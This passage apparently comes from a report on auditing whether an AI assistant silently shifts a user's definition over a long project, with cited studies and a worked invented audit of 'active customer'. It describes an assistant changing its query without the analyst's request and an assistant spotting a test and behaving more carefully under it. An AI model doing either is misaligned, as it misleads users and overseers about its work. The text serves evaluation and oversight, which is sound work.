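A test set chosen in week one can't cover questions nobody has thought of yet. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool whose test set grows along with the instructions. A model suggests difficult cases, and when the user marks an answer as wrong and explains why, the model suggests three similar cases. After each revision of the instructions, the tool runs them on every saved case and shows the old and new answers side by side.

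Sixteen students wrote moderation rules for online comments, using both the tool and a simpler editor. They then labelled 20 new comments themselves. Agreement between the model's labels and the student's had an F1 score of 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 with the editor, where 1 is perfect. Test sets averaged 14.2 cases with the tool and 7.9 with the editor. The tool also suggested changes to the instructions, so the higher agreement can't be attributed to the larger test sets alone.

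*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes *Attune*, a tool whose users score some records themselves and can see how well the AI's scores match theirs after each change to the rules. In an earlier trial of a simpler prototype, one participant complained, "Same prompt, same everything, but now I have a different distribution, why?!" Without a noise floor, meaning a measure of how much scores vary between identical runs, that participant couldn't tell whether the standard had changed.

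The evaluator should add new cases but report results on the original ones separately. If ten hard cases are added in week four, the overall pass rate may fall even though the assistant treats every older case as before.

### Which parts have been tried on AI models

No study described here combines all the parts of the audit to follow a user's definition through a long project.

| Part of the audit | Evidence from AI models | What remains untested |
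|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions in a discarded copy | Ding and colleagues, on an assistant's manner | A definition the user has set |
| Comparison with answers from the start | *SPASM*, on invented characters | A definition the user has set |
| A noise floor from separate new conversations | *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, on confidence | In-or-out verdicts |
| Re-scoring a fixed set | Sunkavalli, on AI graders | Changes during one long conversation |
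| Re-running saved cases after the rules change | Lee and Kahng, in sessions of about an hour | Projects that last weeks |
| The user's verdicts of in, out or open | None; borrowed from research on human labelling | Whether they make an audit more accurate |
| Tracing each reversal and asking the user about it | None; a proposal based on the criteria in earlier sections | Whether evaluators reach the right conclusion |

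### A worked audit of "active customer"

This audit is an invented example. In week one, the analyst applies the 90-day rule to 40 shoppers. She marks 30 as in or out and leaves 10 open: three who only redeemed gift cards, three with refunded orders, two who exchanged an item for another size, and two who pre-ordered but haven't paid.

The evaluator runs the cases twice at turn 0, before the project begins. The assistant matches the analyst on all 30 decided cases in one run and reverses one in the other, so the noise floor is 1 in 30, or about 3%. At turn 200, near the end of week five, the evaluator copies the conversation and runs the cases again in the copy. The assistant reverses 3 of the 30 decided cases, a reversal rate of 10%, and settles 8 of the 10 open ones, a resolution rate of 80%.

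The evaluator finds where each reversal began by trying the case in copies from earlier turns. If the verdict differs at turn 200 but not at turn 100, the change happened between them, so the evaluator tries the copy from turn 150 next. Halving the range each time finds the turn in at most eight steps, because $2^8 = 256 > 200$. This works only if the verdict changes once and is stable between runs.

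| Shopper | Analyst, week one | Assistant, turn 200 | Source of the change | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last bought 60 days ago | In | Out | The analyst's message in week three asking for 30 days | Revision |
| Last bought 200 days ago, logged in yesterday | Out | In | The assistant's new query in week five, with no message from the analyst | Drift |
| Bought a scarf last week, then closed her account | In | Out | None; the verdict also varied at turn 0 | Noise |

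The third shopper needs attention even though nothing has drifted. The analyst thought "anyone who bought something" obviously included her, but the assistant doesn't apply the rule to her reliably. Adding a sentence about closed accounts to the rule would probably help.

Of the eight settled cases, the three gift-card customers follow from the analyst's ruling in week two, so that change is a refinement. The assistant settled the three refunds and two exchanges itself, so these are silent assumptions. The evaluator should check how many open cases the assistant also settled at turn 0. If it was already counting refunds then, the long conversation didn't cause that guess.

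The evaluator then shows the analyst two definitions, without saying which is newer:

- An active customer bought something in the last 30 days.
- An active customer bought something or logged in during the last 30 days.

Another case is the shopper who logged in yesterday but last bought something 200 days ago. The analyst chooses the purchase rule, so the assistant has to correct the query and the week-five report. Even if she had chosen logins, the week-five report would have broken the rule in force when she received it.

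She also rules on refunds and exchanges. The evaluator then changes the 60-day shopper to "out" in the answer key so that the next audit doesn't count a correct verdict as a reversal.

### How much the numbers can show

Three reversals are weak evidence by themselves. The audit found one reversal among the 30 verdicts in the repeat run at turn 0 and three among the 30 at turn 200. If these four reversals had fallen at random, three or more would have landed in the later set about 31% of the time. The audit would also pass a limit like NAEP's, since agreement fell only from 97% to 90%. That limit suits a standard that shifts a little across many answers, but a new login rule can completely change the verdict on one kind of customer without affecting the others.

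Repeating individual cases helps more. If the login shopper is excluded in all ten new runs at turn 0 and included in all ten at turn 200, ordinary variation is a very poor explanation. The query then shows why the verdict changed, and the absence of a message requesting the change shows that the analyst didn't ask for it.

Even finding no reversals in 30 independent cases is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 10%, by the formula used earlier for Sato's trials. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 independent cases. Ten shoppers who all bought a kettle last week count as one case because they aren't independent. The limit applies only to the kinds of customer the evaluator sampled.

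When software checks every change, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example of a judge model. Suppose 5% of changes are drift, and a detector catches 90% of the drift and correctly passes 90% of the other changes. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.045}{0.140} \approx 32\%$$

A second check that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently would raise the share of drift caught to about 81%. Comparing the query with the analyst's messages would be closer to an independent check than running the same judge model again, because it uses different evidence.

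### Cases that miss the change

As with the earlier sample of 20 customers, the audit depends on including someone who logged in without buying. The analyst might easily have left that customer out, since her definition in week one didn't involve logins.

The evaluator should include a case on each side of every boundary, one for each exclusion, and several that fit the term's common meaning but not the analyst's. For "active", these last cases include people who only log in. A model can suggest more cases. When Lee and Kahng simulated users with fixed moderation rules, 63.5% of their tool's cases produced a wrong answer, compared with 3.1% of ordinary generated comments. As with judging, it is safer if the model suggesting cases is different from the assistant.

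Testing with hard cases is an efficient way to find faults, but it makes them look more common than they are. Lee and Kahng's final test used 8 borderline comments and 12 clear ones. With a similar mix, the analyst can see whether the boundary has moved and whether the assistant still handles ordinary customers correctly.

### When the assistant recognises the test

An assistant that receives forty strange customers in one message may recognise a test and read the original rule more carefully than it does for a weekly report. The questions in *ContextEcho* began by asking the model to set its coding task aside, which would defeat the purpose here. The evaluator should instead scatter the cases among several hundred ordinary records, ask for the usual report, and compare the result with the query behind the last real report. If the two treat logins differently, the real query is better evidence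 of what the analyst has been getting.

### The user's time

Lee and Kahng's participants took about three minutes to label 20 short comments, so classifying 40 shoppers might take the analyst six minutes, plus some thought about the hard ones. In later audits, she has to consider only changes she hasn't already explained. In the illustration, she has to answer one question about logins, one about refunds and one about exchanges. One practitioner Lee and Kahng interviewed said people could do a full review only about once a month. Software can run the cases every week and involve her only when a verdict changes.

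### Agreements that don't sort into cases

Some agreements, such as "Write this for the board," apply to a whole document and can't be checked well by sorting individual examples. Similarly, whether a policy draft has kept its purpose may depend on how its sections fit together. The user can mark sample paragraphs as suitable or unsuitable at the start, but a report made entirely of suitable paragraphs can still argue for the wrong thing. Showing her the current draft beside her original statement of purpose is a better check.

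A test case for an instruction about actions should present a situation to act in rather than an item to classify. The evaluator can model this test on the inbox experiment described earlier and run it on copied data.
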